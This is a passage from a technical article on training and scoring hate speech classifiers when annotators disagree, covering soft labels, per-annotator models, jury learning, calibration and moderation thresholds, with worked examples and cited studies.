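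Other comparisons show smaller effects. In *Disagreeing Rationales* (2026), Muscato, Chen and colleagues softened both the labels and the words that annotators had highlighted as their reasons. On HateXplain, a collection of about 20,000 English posts that three annotators each labelled "hateful", "offensive" or "normal", this moved one training method's predictions closer to the annotators' votes and another's slightly further away. Accuracy stayed at about 70% for both. *Quality and Agreement in Multilabel Emotion Annotation* (2026) found that training on hard labels gave the best F1 for recognising emotions, while training on soft labels matched the annotators' uncertainty better.

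Soft labels are still a reasonable default. A developer who already has several labels per post can use them without collecting more data or knowing anything about the annotators.

### One head per annotator

A classifier usually has two parts. The encoder is a language model that turns a post into a list of numbers, and the head is a small final layer that turns those numbers into a score. To keep each annotator's judgements, a developer can give every annotator a separate head on one shared encoder. Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran published the best-known version of this design in 2022.

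For each post, the program compares each annotator's label with the prediction from that annotator's head and adds up the losses. If Dan labelled a post and Carl didn't, training on the post changes Dan's head and the shared encoder but not Carl's head. For a new post, the model gives one prediction per annotator. The developer can count these as votes, report the split, or use only the predictions for annotators who know a certain code.

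Each head needs enough labels to learn from. *Modeling Human Perspectives with Socio-Demographic Representations* (Zhang and Çöltekin, 2026) tested the design on two datasets with more than 2,000 annotators each, many of whom had given about 20 labels or fewer. On the hate speech data, the heads predicted individual annotators' labels with an F1 of 0.61, compared with 0.42 for a model trained on majority labels and 0.69 to 0.73 for models that used annotators' demographic profiles. So the design is better suited to a small team that labels thousands of posts than to a large crowd whose members label twenty each. It also has no head for annotators who join later.

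### Annotator embeddings

An annotator embedding is a short list of numbers that the model learns for each annotator and combines with the text. The rest of the network is the same for every annotator, so the model has far less to learn about each one. *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) used 32 numbers per annotator.

In an invented model, each annotator has a single number, k, and each post has one value for open hostility and one for coded content:

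log-odds of "hateful" = open hostility + k × coded content

Dan's k is 1 and Tom's is 0. An openly hateful post has values of 2 and 0, so the model predicts an 88% probability that each man will call it hateful. For a coded attack with values of −2 and 4, the log-odds are 2 for Dan, which is again 88%, but −2 for Tom, or 12%.

An embedding can represent this difference because its effect depends on the text, whereas the Rasch model gives each annotator a single level of strictness. But a model with embeddings has to learn from the labels that some posts contain coded content. It would need many coded posts, and preferably several annotators like Dan, to distinguish knowledge of the codes from one person's quirks.

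### Clusters of like-minded annotators

If most annotators have given too few labels to model individually, a developer can pool those who label alike. Belay, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Majority Voting*, do this without any personal information:

1. Measure the agreement between every two annotators on the posts that both labelled, using Cohen's kappa.
2. Treat 1 minus kappa as the distance between them, and let a standard clustering program sort the annotators into a few groups, usually three.
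3. Take the majority label within each cluster.
4. Train a shared encoder with one head per cluster.
5. For a new post, let the clusters vote.

Across 13 hate speech datasets, 12 of them in African languages, models trained on the overall majority label had an average macro-F1 of 61.2, compared with 73.9 for this method. But the average exaggerates the benefit of clustering. Seven datasets had so few annotators that each "cluster" was one person. On the other six, heads for clusters beat heads for individuals three times and lost three times. Some of the majority-trained models had also failed. The one for isiZulu scored 21.0, roughly the score from giving every post the same label.

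Clustering annotators by how they label could in principle group people who know a code, whatever their background. In the earlier example, Dan agrees with each of his four colleagues on 90 of the 100 posts, a kappa of about 0.74, while the four agree perfectly with one another. The program would put Dan in a cluster of his own. Real annotators often contradict even themselves, which could easily hide a gap of that size. Even if Dan got his own cluster, the other two clusters would outvote it in step 5. A developer interested in codes should cluster annotators by their labels on coded posts alone, or by what they said the expressions can mean. The developer should also look at the clusters' separate predictions before combining them by vote.

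### Demographic inputs

A developer can also give the model each annotator's age, gender, race or education. Since demographic groups differ only modestly on average, this information can't add much about any one person. The question is whether a model can use it to predict the labels of annotators who weren't in its training data.

In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) tested whether information about an annotator helps Llama 3 8B, an open language model from Meta, predict that annotator's labels. They used about 147,000 labels from 2,614 American annotators on offensiveness, safety and three other subjective questions. The model received each text with the annotator's profile, an identification number, both, or neither. On new texts labelled by annotators seen in training, profiles helped a little and identification numbers helped much more. Neither helped noticeably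 with new annotators.

The small benefit of profiles was largest for annotators whose combination of age, gender, race and education nobody else shared, and there was no consistent benefit for those with common combinations. The model had apparently used rare profiles to identify individual annotators, learning how one particular 62-year-old woman labels posts, for example, but little about how women of that age generally label them.

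Zhang and Çöltekin's better results with profiles may also have come from models recognising individual annotators. They divided their data by text, so nearly all the annotators in the hate speech test had also appeared in training. They also used seven traits, which probably gave many annotators a unique profile. Their results are still useful to a developer who wants to predict how her existing annotators would label new posts, but they are poor evidence that a model can stand in for a group.

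### A gate for demographic corrections

Cai and Zafarani (2026), in *When Does Demographic Information Help?*, examined when profiles are useful. They randomly split the Measuring Hate Speech corpus into training and test sets 1,400 times and compared models with and without profiles on each split. Profiles tended to help more when annotators mostly agreed on the training comments, when there were more of those comments, and when the profiles in the test set had also appeared in training.

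Disagreement in the test set also helped (a correlation of 0.26), but only when the data included the answer "unclear". Removing that answer also removed most of the recorded disagreement, so the correlation fell to 0.01. This is another reason to let annotators answer "unclear" and to keep those answers.

These are correlations, and the conditions overlap, so they don't show that any one of them causes the benefit. But they suggested a design in which the profile affects the result only when the text leaves the model unsure. Cai and Zafarani first train a model on the text alone and then freeze it. A second, smaller model uses the text and the profile to compute a correction, r. A gate, α, decides how much of the correction to apply:

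α = σ((u − τ) ÷ T)

final score = text score + α × r

The uncertainty, u, is 0 when the text model is certain and 1 when it is split evenly. The function σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The gate is half open when u equals τ, and T sets how gradually it opens. The scores are log-odds.

In an invented case, τ is 0.8 and T is 0.1, and the correction for a stricter-than-average profile is 0.6:

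| "Hateful" from text alone | Uncertainty, u | Gate, α | "Hateful" after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.97 | 0.85 | 53% |
| 10% | 0.47 | 0.04 | 10% |
| 5% | 0.29 | 0.006 | 5% |

The correction changes the verdict on the doubtful post and leaves the others alone.

Cai and Zafarani measured how often a model ranks a hateful example above a harmless one. With their best encoder, the gated correction raised this from 87.1% to 87.4% on the Measuring Hate Speech corpus, and from 71.6% to 75.7% on a smaller Reddit dataset whose creators chose comments partly for disagreement. Adding the profile to the text instead gained about half as much. The improvement came mainly from contested comments, and the correction worsened results on some unanimous ones.

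The larger gain, on Reddit, is less certain because that test reused annotators from training, so the model could again have used rare profiles to identify individual annotators. The corpus test used only annotators who were new to the model, so its 0.3-point gain is a better estimate of how much profiles help with unfamiliar annotators.

### Jury learning

A model that predicts each annotator's label still leaves open whose predictions should count. Gordon and colleagues proposed that the developer answer this explicitly by choosing a jury, as follows:

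1. The developer trains a model to predict how each annotator in the dataset would label any post, using embeddings for the text, the annotator and the annotator's groups.
2. She decides who should fill the seats, for example six members of the targeted group and six other people.
3. For each new post, the program draws annotators at random who fit those descriptions and predicts their labels.
4. It combines the predictions into a verdict by majority vote, or by averaging if the labels are ratings.
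5. It repeats the draw many times (the researchers used 100 juries) and returns the verdict of the median jury.

Suppose 80% of readers from the targeted group would call a post hateful, and 30% of other readers would. If the targeted group has 20% of the jury seats, the average vote for "hateful" is 0.2 × 80% + 0.8 × 30%, or 40%, and the post stays up. If it has half the seats, the average is 0.5 × 80% + 0.5 × 30%, or 55%, and the verdict changes even though no reader's opinion has. On a jury of twelve, the average passes 50% once the targeted group has five seats.

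Drawing juries repeatedly shows how secure a verdict is. If each jury had six members who voted independently, just over half the juries would have a majority for "hateful", about a quarter would tie, and the rest would have a majority against. From these figures, a developer can see that the 55% verdict is fragile.

The original study, from 2022, used 107,620 social media comments, each rated by five people on a scale from 0 to 4. The jury model's predictions for individual annotators were off by 0.61 points on average. The error rose to 0.81 when the model knew only the annotators' groups, and a standard classifier that ignored who was rating had an error of 0.90. The standard classifier was worst for black annotators, with an error of 1.12, compared with 0.65 for the jury model.

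Gordon and colleagues then asked 18 moderators of online communities to design juries for a hypothetical platform. The juries the researchers could analyse had 2.9 times the share of non-white members in the dataset, and they reversed 13.6% of the standard classifier's decisions on average. The researchers did not run a jury with the same make-up as the dataset for comparison, so some of the reversals may have come from the change of model rather than the choice of jurors.

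The method's main merit is that it makes visible the political choice of whose judgments count. A majority vote also has a jury, but it consists of whoever happened to label the data. Gordon and colleagues acknowledge that a developer could pick a jury to get the verdict she wants, and that choosing racist jurors would produce a racist model. They recommend that companies publish the composition of their juries so that outsiders can at least argue about it.

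Coded speech makes it harder to choose a jury. Gordon and colleagues suggest changing the jury to suit the subject, for instance by adding women when a post contains "#metoo". But Frank's post never mentions Jews, so such a rule would not add Jewish readers. The developer would need to recognise the code before she could choose the right jury. If she has tested her annotators' knowledge of codes, she could reserve some seats on every jury for people who know many of them.

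### Results on contested posts

Two experiments from 2026 compared hard labels, soft labels and per-annotator heads directly. Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026), in *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, trained three versions of BERT, a small language model that Google released in 2018, on HateXplain. They checked each version's answers against the majority label:

| | Hard labels | Soft labels | Per-annotator heads |
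|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on unanimous posts | 80.1% | 80.2% | 82.6% |
| Accuracy on contested posts | 57.9% | 57.7% | 54.5% |
| Accuracy on contested posts with the majority label "offensive" | 45.4% | 46.2% | 24.5% |
| Average confidence in wrong answers about "hateful" versus "offensive" | 71% | 65% | 50% |

Accuracy fell by 22 points on contested posts with hard or soft labels and by 28 points with heads. Some drop is expected because when three annotators split two to one, one picked at random matches the majority only 67% of the time. It is therefore unreasonable to expect a model to reach 80% on such posts.

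The heads probably did poorly because of how their predictions were combined. The researchers gave a head to each of the 106 annotators who had labelled at least 50 posts, and averaged all 106 predictions for every post. They point out that averaging can hide the minority views that individual heads have learned. The average also includes predictions for many people who never saw the post, while the majority label came from just three. The experiment is therefore a fair test of averaging heads, but it provides little evidence of how well each head had learned its annotator's judgement.

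Lower confidence in wrong answers seems safer, but averaging 106 differing predictions may also lower confidence in correct ones. The table covers only wrong answers, so we can't tell how well low confidence would identify the model's mistakes.

Bazaid and Zubiaga (2026), in *What Majority Labels Hide*, gave the heads better conditions. They collected 6,731 YouTube comments in Saudi, Egyptian and Moroccan Arabic, and the same three native speakers labelled every comment in their dialect as sexist or not. Each head therefore had well over a thousand labels to learn from, and only the three relevant heads voted on a comment. They trained two Arabic language models, each in all three versions. These are the averages for the models they trained on all three dialects together:

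| | Hard labels | Soft labels | Per-annotator heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Macro-F1 against the majority label | 0.765 | 0.774 | 0.774 |
| Average gap between predicted and actual share of "sexist" votes | 25 points | 23 points | 22 points |

This time the heads did no worse than the alternatives. But across both models and all the test sets, none of the 16 comparisons with hard labels showed a clear difference in macro-F1.

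Soft labels brought predictions closer to the vote share on contested comments in seven of eight comparisons, but moved them further away on unanimous comments in six. Both can happen when a model's predictions become less extreme without the model getting better at telling which comments are contested. In an invented example, two of three annotators call one comment sexist, and all three call another sexist. A hard-label model predicts 95% for both, so it is 28 points too high on the contested comment and 5 points too low on the unanimous one. A soft-label model predicts 85% for both, so it is 18 points too high and 15 points too low.

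Bazaid and Zubiaga checked how often a model was less certain about a contested comment than about a unanimous one, where guessing would give 50%. The best result on any test set was 67%, and a simple program that only weighs the words in a comment scored 59% on the same comments. A developer who wants to send contested posts to human reviewers can't rely on these models to find them.

Bazaid and Zubiaga also tried GPT-5.6 Terra, a much larger model from OpenAI, without training it on their data. They gave it the annotators' definition of sexism and a few examples. It reached a macro-F1 of 0.80 when they asked for a verdict and 0.81 when they asked how many of three annotators would call the comment sexist. Asking for a count also brought its answers closer to the votes. But on most of the test sets it was no better than the word-weighing program at distinguishing contested comments from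 unanimous ones. It also flagged comments that the annotators read as religious advice, such as one saying that the hijab is an obligation for Muslim women. Asking a large model to count votes doesn't make it apply the annotators' standard of sexism instead of its own.

### Why keeping disagreement often buys little

If 60% of readers call a post hateful, a model that predicts 60% and a model that predicts 95% will both label it hateful at a 50% cutoff. If the developer uses only that label and measures it against the majority label, even perfect soft-label training can't improve the result on that post. She benefits only if she uses the predicted percentage itself, for example by sending every post between 30% and 70% to a moderator.

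Hard labels also preserve much of the disagreement among readers when a dataset contains many similar posts, even though each label hides the split on its own post. Suppose a dataset contains 1,000 posts that the model can't tell apart, and 40% of all readers would call each one hateful. With three annotators per post, the majority will say "hateful" for about 352 of them, as the earlier calculation showed. A model trained on those hard labels does best by predicting a 35% probability of "hateful", while one trained on soft labels would predict 40%. Hard labels lose more of the disagreement when few readers object. If 10% would call the posts hateful, the hard-label model would learn to predict about 3%.

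The soft labels are only rough estimates of how readers divide. Three annotators can produce only four different shares, and if all three happen to agree on a post that readers dispute, the label wrongly indicates that readers agree.

The text may also contain no sign of who will object. HateXplain's annotators highlighted the words that led to their decision. Muhumuza and colleagues found that, among pairs who split between "hateful" and "offensive", 58% had highlighted words that overlapped by more than half. These annotators had apparently noticed the same things but drawn the line between offensive and hateful in different places. A model trained only on the text can learn that such posts divide people, but not which side a given reader will take. Predicting that requires information about the reader, which is why annotators' identification numbers helped so much in the experiments by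 Orlikowski and colleagues.

Muhumuza and colleagues show that three common training methods fail to match the majority on contested posts. They conclude that developers have to fix the problem when they collect labels, for instance by using a graded scale of harm, but they did not test such a scale.

The choice of method should depend on what the developer needs. Soft labels are enough if she wants scores that better reflect disagreement among annotators. She needs annotator-specific heads or embeddings if she wants to see which annotators would object, and a jury if she has to defend whose objections count. In all three cases she has to keep the individual predictions or scores until the final decision, because averaging them early hides much of the disagreement that a majority vote would hide.

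### When no annotator knew the code

Suppose all ten annotators of the cosmopolitan post had known only the word's ordinary meaning and had chosen "not hateful". The soft label would be 100% "not hateful", every head would learn that label, and clustering would find no disagreement. A jury of any composition would still label the post "not hateful". Gordon and colleagues say that their method handles errors about a few jurors well, but is less robust to errors that affect most of them.

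Training on such labels can even make a model worse. Large language models often learn coded meanings from their original training text, as GPT-3 had for most of the expressions in the glossary. Training one of these models further on hundreds of coded attacks labelled "not hateful" teaches it to pass posts that it might otherwise have flagged.

A few informed annotators help only if the method gives their labels some weight. If one annotator in ten recognises coded language in a post and labels it hateful, a soft label trains the model to predict a 10% probability of hate. That prediction would leave the hypothetical gate above almost shut, so correcting for the annotator's profile would have almost no effect. The design treats confidence as a sign that the text is clear, but a model can also be confident because nearly everyone who labelled its training data missed the same thing.

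The developer can correct this before training if she has recorded what the annotators know. She can train on the labels they gave after reading an explanation of the code, or compute the soft label from informed annotators alone. In the earlier example, where only a fifth of the pool knew the code, using only informed labels would raise the training target from 10% to 50%. For the original cosmopolitan post, the target would move only from 40% to 43%, because the seven informed annotators split three to four.

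## Scoring a model when the reference labels disagree

Most developers test a classifier by comparing its answers with the majority label on posts they kept out of training. If the annotators disagreed about those posts, the classifier's answers can match nearly every majority label and still differ from the labels many annotators gave.

### The agreement ceiling

Suppose ten annotators label every post in a test set. They are unanimous on half the posts and split six to four on the rest. A model that always gives the majority's answer has an accuracy of 100%. But if a developer picks one annotator at random for each post, the model will match that person on all the unanimous posts and on only 60% of the contested ones:

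0.5 × 100% + 0.5 × 60% = 80%

No model that gives one answer per post can do better, so 80% is the agreement ceiling of this test set.

A model that scores 95% against the majority matches at most 79% of the individual labels, and it may match as few as 75%. A wrong answer on a unanimous post contradicts all ten annotators, while a wrong answer on a contested post contradicts six instead of four. Accuracy can therefore rank two models in the wrong order:

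| Model | Errors | Accuracy against the majority | Match with individual labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5% of posts, all unanimous | 95% | 75% |
| B | 10% of posts, all contested | 90% | 78% |

When annotators disagree, a model that gives one answer per tweet can't match every label. In *Latent Hatred*, a collection of tweets from US hate groups, all three workers agreed on 45.6% of tweets, exactly two agreed on 49.7%, and all three differed on the remaining 4.7%. A model can therefore match at most 0.456 + 0.497 × 2/3 + 0.047 × 1/3 of the labels, or about 80%.

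Even that is too generous, because each annotator's own vote counts towards the majority. If 60% of all readers would choose one label, the members of a three-person panel will match the panel's majority 76% of the time on average. A developer can avoid this by hiding one annotator's label and comparing the model with it. Bisharat, Skees and colleagues (2026) did this in one of their cyberbullying tests in *Calibrate, Don't Retrain*. Small panels also penalise correct answers. On a post that splits readers 60 to 40, a model that chooses the label most readers would choose will still contradict the majority of three annotators 35% of the time.

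Bisharat and colleagues scored both models and people. Five workers had graded Instagram comments as mild, moderate or severe bullying. A single worker's macro-F1 against the majority of the other four was 0.53, while the best models reached 0.68 to 0.70. That doesn't make the models better judges of bullying, because they were trained to predict the majority label, while each worker gave only their own reading.

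### The disagreement deconvolution

A model also loses marks when it contradicts a label that someone gave by mistake. Gordon, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *The Disagreement Deconvolution*, proposed a way to remove such labels before scoring, a year before Gordon's work on jury learning. They estimate how annotators would divide if each gave her usual answer, and then score the model against those answers:

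1. Find annotators who labelled the same post twice. Among posts with similar vote splits, work out how often they contradicted themselves, r.
2. Convert r into a flip rate, f, the chance that a label differs from the annotator's usual answer. She contradicts herself when exactly one of her two labels is a flip, so r = 2f(1 − f), which gives f = (1 − √(1 − 2r)) ÷ 2.
3. Correct the vote share. If s is the share of annotators whose usual answer is "hateful", the observed share is s(1 − f) + (1 − s)f. Therefore s = (observed share − f) ÷ (1 − 2f), with any negative result set to zero.
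4. Draw at least ten labels per post from the corrected shares, and compute any ordinary score against them.

In a 1.8-million-comment dataset from Jigsaw, a Google unit, annotators contradicted themselves 29.1% of the time on one group of contested comments. That implies a flip rate of about 17.6%. Correcting for it changes a vote of six to four to about 65 to 35, and would raise the ceiling in the ten-annotator example from 80% to about 83%.

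Gordon and colleagues applied the method to a toxicity model that was popular at the time and to a hypothetical model that always gives the majority label. ROC AUC is the chance that a model ranks a toxic comment above a harmless one.

| Model and test labels | ROC AUC | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real model, majority labels | 0.973 | 0.527 | 0.827 |
| Real model, corrected individual labels | 0.726 | 0.514 | 0.499 |
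| Imaginary model, corrected individual labels | 0.734 | 0.774 | 0.494 |

The real model is long out of date, but a newer one wouldn't change the last row, which depends only on the annotators. The imaginary model still had an accuracy of 91% on a task with less disagreement, naming the object in a photograph.

No classifier could have a higher accuracy than the imaginary model, but classifiers can exceed its scores in the table, which Gordon and colleagues call the highest that any classifier could reach. A classifier that flags everything has a recall of 1, and the real model's recall was already slightly higher than the imaginary one's. A model that predicted the exact share of "toxic" votes would also have a better ROC AUC than one that answers only yes or no.

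A test of the method used 2,662 cases in which an annotator had labelled the same comment at least three times, which showed the annotator's usual answer. The correction brought measured accuracy 27% closer to the accuracy computed from those usual answers, but most of the error remained.

The correction can also erase the votes of annotators who recognise coded attacks. Suppose one annotator in ten recognises a coded attack and would label it hateful every time. If annotators flip 10% of their labels on other posts with nine-to-one votes, step 3 gives (0.1 − 0.1) ÷ 0.8 = 0, which removes her vote. Tom, who doesn't know the code, answers "not hateful" just as consistently, and the method treats his answer as a stable view. A developer should estimate flip rates separately for annotators who know the codes.

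### Measuring the distance between distributions

A model that predicts what share of annotators will choose each label needs a different kind of score. In the 2025 Learning with Disagreements competition, Leonardelli and colleagues used two measures of the distance between the predicted and actual shares, both 0 for a perfect prediction.

Manhattan distance adds up the absolute differences between the predicted and actual shares. The cosmopolitan post got 40% "hateful" and 60% "not hateful". A model that predicts 20% and 80% is off by 20 percentage points (0.2) on each label, so the distance is 0.4.

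Wasserstein distance suits ratings on a scale, where some mistakes are worse than others. *BoN Appetit Team at LeWiDi-2025* (2025) describes it as the work needed to turn one distribution into another, which is the share of ratings moved times the distance they move. Suppose half the annotators rate a post 1 out of 6 and half rate it 2. If a model predicts half 1s and half 3s, half the ratings have to move one step, so the distance is 0.5. If it predicts half 1s and half 6s, half the ratings have to move four steps, so the distance is 2. Manhattan distance is 1 in both cases because it ignores how far apart the ratings are.

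Earlier competitions scored models with cross-entropy, the usual training loss. Xu and Jurgens cite work showing that it can penalize equally large mistakes differently. For example, if annotators split 50–50 and a model predicts 90–10, the loss is 0.51 above its minimum. If annotators split 90–10 and the model predicts 50–50, the loss is 0.37 above its minimum. The Manhattan distance is 0.8 in both cases.

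But Manhattan distance has its own weakness when few people label each post. Suppose 10% of readers would call a post hateful and three annotators label it. All three will choose "not hateful" 73% of the time. The Brier score, which adds up the squared differences instead, gives a different verdict on two possible predictions (lower is better):

| Predicted share of "hateful" | Average Manhattan distance | Average Brier score |
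|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.20 | 0.08 |
| 10%, the correct share | 0.29 | 0.06 |

Manhattan distance favours a model that ignores the minority of readers. The Brier score is safer for coded posts, where that minority may be the only readers who understand the text.

### The Learning with Disagreements competition

The competition had two tasks, predicting the distribution of labels and predicting individual annotators' labels. In both, the organisers' baseline always gave the most common answer in the training data. The last column gives the error rate for the irony and inference datasets, which have yes-or-no labels. For sarcasm and paraphrase, it gives the average error as a share of the rating scale.

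| Dataset | Texts | Annotators | Distance from the distribution, best team (baseline) | Error on individual labels, best team (baseline) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarcasm | 7,036 | 872 | 0.75 (1.17) | 15.6% (23.9%) |
| Irony, in nine languages | 18,778 | 506 | 0.42 (0.52) | 28.9% (31.6%) |
| Paraphrase | 500 | 4 | 0.98 (3.23) | 8.0% (36.2%) |
| Inference | 500 | 4 | 0.23 (0.60) | 12.4% (34.5%) |

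*Opt-ICL at LeWiDi-2025* (2025) describes the overall winner, a system that gave a language model as many of an annotator's earlier labels as would fit in the prompt and had it predict the next one. The system came first or joint first on sarcasm and irony in both tasks. Team twinhter's smaller model, built on BERT, scored best on paraphrase and inference. The three leading teams all predicted individual annotators' labels and combined the predictions into distributions.

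The irony dataset most resembles a hate speech dataset, since a large crowd labelled it and each text got about five labels. The winner's predictions for individual annotators in that dataset beat the baseline by less than three percentage points, and no other team clearly beat the baseline. The large gains came on datasets with only four annotators, where the leading teams also used the annotators' written explanations. Leonardelli and colleagues acknowledge that every annotator in the test data had also appeared in training, so the competition doesn't show how well any system would predict the labels of a new annotator.

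### Calibration when people disagree

A model is calibrated if its probabilities match actual frequencies, so that about 70% of the posts it scores as 70% likely to be hateful are hateful. Developers usually check this against the majority label. Baan, Aziz and colleagues (2022), in *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree*, argue that this check is unsound for disputed items. Suppose annotators split six to four in favour of "not hateful" on each of 100 posts. A model that gives each post a 60% chance of being "not hateful" matches the annotators' split exactly. But the majority label is "not hateful" all 100 times, so by the usual check the model is 40 percentage points too cautious.

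Baan and colleagues compare a model's predictions with annotators' votes post by post, because the average prediction can match the average vote even when every individual prediction is wrong. Suppose 80% of annotators call each post in one half of a dataset hateful, and 20% call each post in the other half hateful. A model that predicts 50% for every post matches the average vote but is off by 30 percentage points on each post.

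The usual fix for an overconfident model is temperature scaling, which divides the model's log-odds by a number, T. With T = 2, a prediction of 95% becomes 81%. In *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough*, Dogah (2026) chose T once to fit majority labels and once to fit the shares of votes. Fitting to majority labels matched the votes less well in all nine tests. The Brier score was worse by an average of 0.079 for sentence inference, but by only 0.003 for photographs, where people disagree less. The language models were small, and on one of the two inference datasets they were right only about half the time, so the gap may be a different size for better models.

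Bisharat and colleagues tested the limits of such repairs on 9,553 bullying comments. All five workers had given the same grade to only 4.1% of them.

| Model | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Trained on majority labels | 0.294 |
| The same, with temperature scaling fitted to majority labels | 0.182 |
| The same, with a 12-number adjustment fitted to the votes instead | 0.144 |
| Trained on soft labels, with the same adjustment | 0.137 |
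| Best possible score with five labels per comment | 0.069 |

The first four models had nearly identical macro-F1 scores, between 0.68 and 0.70, so a developer who scored them only against the majority label would have missed an improvement that halved the Brier score. Most of that improvement came from adjusting a model after training, so a company could get it without retraining. But the adjustment didn't help the model find contested comments. When a contested comment was paired with a clear one, the model was more uncertain about the contested one only 54% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

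A language model can also score better on one measure and worse on another. *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (2025) compared two ways of getting vote shares from language models. Asking a model for percentages gave a closer match to the annotators' votes, but asking it the same question many times and counting the answers was better at finding the majority label.

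### Scores for each group

An average over all annotators can hide a group whose labels a model predicts badly. In an irony dataset studied by Bisharat and colleagues, men and women called almost the same share of texts ironic (32% and 30%), but their majority labels differed on 26% of the texts. Training on soft labels slightly improved the adjusted model's Brier score for both groups, to 0.205 for men and 0.244 for women, but the gap stayed the same. The model gives one prediction per text, so it can't match both groups when they read the text differently.

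Part of a gap like this can come from a difference in how many people from each group label a post. If 40% of each group would call a post hateful, a perfect prediction has an average Brier score of 0.48 ÷ n when n people from the group label the post. That is 0.16 with three labels and 0.24 with two. Developers who publish scores by group should therefore also publish the number of labels behind each score.

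Xu and Jurgens add that most such comparisons report a gap without saying what result would be fair. For coded speech, grouping annotators by whether they know the code is also useful, because a score for Jewish annotators would combine Leah, who missed the hostile meaning, with Naomi, who considered it.

### Contested and unanimous posts

On HateXplain, the model that Muhumuza and colleagues trained on majority labels was 22 percentage points less accurate on contested posts than on unanimous ones. Its overall accuracy of 69% does not show this gap. Half the test posts were contested, and removing enough of them to bring that share down to a fifth would have raised the same model's accuracy to about 76%.

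Separate scores also show different weaknesses in different models. The models that Bisharat and colleagues trained on soft labels matched the votes worst on unanimous comments, because they rarely made near-certain predictions. *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty* (2026) tested four language models on emotions, including GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, and found the opposite pattern. All four were furthest from the human labels on texts that divided people completely.

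A developer who puts every split vote in a contested test set will include many posts that nobody really disputes, so the set needs checking before use. In *ToxiREX* (2026), a dataset on the reasoning behind toxic comments, annotators initially gave identical answers for between 34% and 82% of comments, depending on the question. They then discussed why their answers differed. After they corrected errors and accepted some differing answers as equally right, the lowest figure rose to 72%.

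The unanimous set needs checking too, because a coded attack can end up there if none of its annotators knew the code.

### When the model and the annotators miss the same code

In the earlier example, only a fifth of the annotators knew the code, and half of those called the post hateful. Suppose two models predict the share of "hateful" votes:

| Model's prediction | Distance from the whole pool (10% "hateful") | Distance from annotators who know the code (50% "hateful") |
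|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0 | 0.8 |
| 50% | 0.8 | 0 |

The model that predicts 10% matches the pool perfectly by Manhattan distance, but it reproduces the pool's ignorance. The model that predicts what informed readers think scores much worse. None of the methods above corrects this when the developer applies them to the whole pool. Calibrating the second model to the pool's votes would even push its prediction towards 10%.

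The developer needs a separate test on posts whose meaning is known from evidence other than the annotators' votes. It should contain both coded attacks and ordinary uses of the same expressions, since a model could otherwise pass by flagging every post that contains "cosmopolitan". The developer should score the model against the individual labels that annotators give after reading an explanation of the code. These annotators will still disagree about some posts, but the model's score will depend on how they judge the posts rather than on whether they understood them.

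### A reporting sheet

A one-page sheet could give readers what they need to judge a published classifier. This example describes an invented classifier that its developer advertises as 95% accurate. The main test set has 1,000 posts. Labelers were unanimous on half of them and split six to four on the other half.

| What to report | Invented classifier | How to read it |
|---|---|---|
| What the label records | Breach of a written rule that covers coded attacks | Without this, a reader can't tell what an error is |
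| Annotators | Ten per post, typically two who know the codes | The other eight may have missed coded attacks |
| Date of the labels | March 2025 | Some codes may have changed since |
| Posts left out | 60 tied votes | The hardest posts are missing |
| Accuracy against the majority | 95% (unanimous 100%, contested 90%) | All the errors are on contested posts |
| Accuracy of always answering "not hateful" | 85% | The classifier improves on this by 10 points |
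| Match with individual labels | 79%, with a ceiling of 80% | Better training can add little on these labels |
| Brier score | 0.05, with a best possible score of about 0.02 | The predicted shares are close to the votes |
| Brier score by group | 0.10 for the targeted group (three labels per post), 0.06 for others (seven labels) | The smaller number of labels could explain the whole gap |
| Coded attacks caught, in a separate test | 10 of 50 | It misses 80% of them |
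| Ordinary uses of the same expressions wrongly flagged | 2 of 50 | It isn't just reacting to the words |

If a developer publishes the individual votes and the model's predictions, a reader can calculate most of the scores for the main test set. The last two rows require new work because the votes don't show who knew the codes. A reader with access to the classifier can do some of this work by testing it on a few dozen posts of her own, half of them coded attacks and half ordinary uses of the same expressions.

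## Deciding whether to remove, limit or leave a disputed post

A reporting sheet helps outsiders judge a classifier, but the platform that runs it still has to decide whether to remove, limit or leave each post. When annotators split four to six over a post like Frank's, the platform can't decide from the vote alone. It also needs to know how likely the post is to break a rule and how bad each possible mistake would be.

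### Why a vote share is not a probability of violation

If 40% of readers call a post hateful, that figure describes the readers. Whether the post breaks a rule depends on what the rule bans. In this invented example, a platform has two batches of 1,000 posts:

| Batch | Readers who say "hateful" | Posts that break the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Crude jokes, most of which the rule allows | 40% | 50 |
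| Coded attacks, most of which the rule bans | 10% | 900 |

Suppose the platform removes any post with more than a 25% chance of breaking the rule, and uses the vote share as its estimate of that chance. It will remove all the jokes, 950 of them wrongly, and leave up all the coded posts, 900 of which break the rule.

The share of users who find a post hateful can differ from the chance that the post breaks the rule, even when the rule is about readers' reactions. Suppose a platform bans any post that most of its users would find hateful, and four out of ten randomly chosen users find a post hateful. If every possible split among all users was equally likely before the ten were asked, there is a 27% chance that most users would find the post hateful. If 40 out of 100 find it hateful, the chance is only about 2%. The share is 40% both times, but a platform that removes posts with at least a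 25% chance of breaking the rule should remove the post in the first case and leave it up in the second.

A platform can estimate the probability that a post breaks a rule by having trained reviewers apply the rule to a sample of posts with similar classifier scores. The reviewers see the thread and an explanation of any coded meaning. If 30 of 100 posts that score about 0.6 break the rule, a post with that score has an estimated 30% chance of breaking it. When reviewers still disagree, the platform has to say whose decision is final, because the probability is a prediction of that decision.

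### Working out the threshold

Let p be the probability that a post breaks the rule. Suppose removing a permitted post does 1 unit of harm and leaving a violating post up does 3.

1. Leaving the post up does harm only if it breaks the rule, so the expected cost is 3p.
2. Removing it does harm only if the rule permits it, so the expected cost is 1 − p.
3. Removal is cheaper when 3p is greater than 1 − p, which means when p is above 1/4, or 25%.

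In general, the threshold is the cost of a wrongful removal divided by the sum of the two costs:

| Cost of leaving a violating post up, compared with a wrongful removal | Remove when the probability exceeds |
|---|---|
| Nine times as much | 10% |
| Three times as much | 25% |
| The same | 50% |
| One-third as much | 75% |

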